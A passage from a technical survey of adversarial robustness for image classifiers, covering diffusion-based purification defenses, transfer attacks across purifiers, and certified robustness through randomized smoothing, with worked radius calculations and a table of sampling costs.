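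NADD's 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet, under AutoAttack at 4/255, is the best current figure for a diffusion purifier tested against an attack with full gradients. It may be best treated as an upper limit, because the defense's designers reported it themselves and AutoAttack overestimated DiffPure's accuracy by 17 points compared with PGD. Nguyen and colleagues also conjecture that the extra noise is important for "deceiving white-box attacks", although they deny relying on obfuscated gradients. If the noise mainly distorts the attacker's gradient estimates, an attacker who averages over more runs should do better.

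*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) purifies images using models that learn to fill in hidden patches from visible ones, instead of diffusion models. The paper reports that imperceptible adversarial changes greatly alter which patches the model relies on, which makes its reconstructions much worse. The defense adjusts the input to undo this disturbance, and the paper reports the best results so far on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet. Because purification is an optimization over the input, as in Defense-GAN, a convincing attack has to differentiate through it, and Defense-GAN's first evaluation went wrong at this step.

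*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) tested whether keeping the purifier secret helps the defender. The attacker knows the classifier but computes the attack on a different, publicly available diffusion purifier. On images that every system had labeled correctly, these attacks at 4/255 succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across eight purifiers that filter, compress or denoise. The average includes weak defenses such as JPEG compression, so it doesn't describe the best diffusion purifiers. But MagNet's secret autoencoders had failed in the same way, and both failures fit the study's explanation that defenses built for the same purpose tend to stay sensitive to the same changes.

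### What noise and a majority vote can prove

All these robust accuracies could fall again when someone finds a better attack. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini et al., 2022), which appeared at about the same time as DiffPure, describes a related method with a guarantee that no attack can break. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, denoises them with a diffusion model, classifies the results and returns the most common label.

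Suppose that the winning label gets a share p of all possible noisy copies. An attacker who changes the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations. The share can drop most if a flat boundary at right angles to δ separates the copies with that label from the rest. Even then, the label keeps a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stays above one half, and the label still wins, for every change with an ℓ2 norm below:

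R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

When pixel values range from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99 give a certified radius R of 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. If only 90% of the copies receive the label, R falls to 0.32.

The proof makes no assumption about manifolds and holds for any denoiser, even a bad one. The generative model matters because ordinary classifiers do poorly on noisy images. A better diffusion model gives the classifier cleaner images, which raises p and therefore the radius that the proof guarantees.

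Most of the computation goes into estimating p. Because the defender can only sample, they have to use a value that p exceeds with high confidence. The table gives the best case, in which every copy gets the same label, for σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence.

| Noisy copies | Value of p the defender can rely on | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
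| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the radius than the one before. One denoising step per copy is enough for the proof, but a step takes about 0.04 seconds on an ImageNet image, according to timings by Nguyen and colleagues. Processing 10,000 copies one after another would therefore take about seven minutes. Kassis and colleagues consider such procedures too computationally demanding for practical use, and their own majority vote over ten runs has no guarantee.

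With σ = 0.25, certifying the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 takes about 300 copies that all agree. The ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74, and certifying that radius with the same σ would take about four trillion copies that all agree, which is infeasible. More noise would reduce the number, but σ = 1 is as large as the whole range from black to white, and most of the denoised picture would be a guess.
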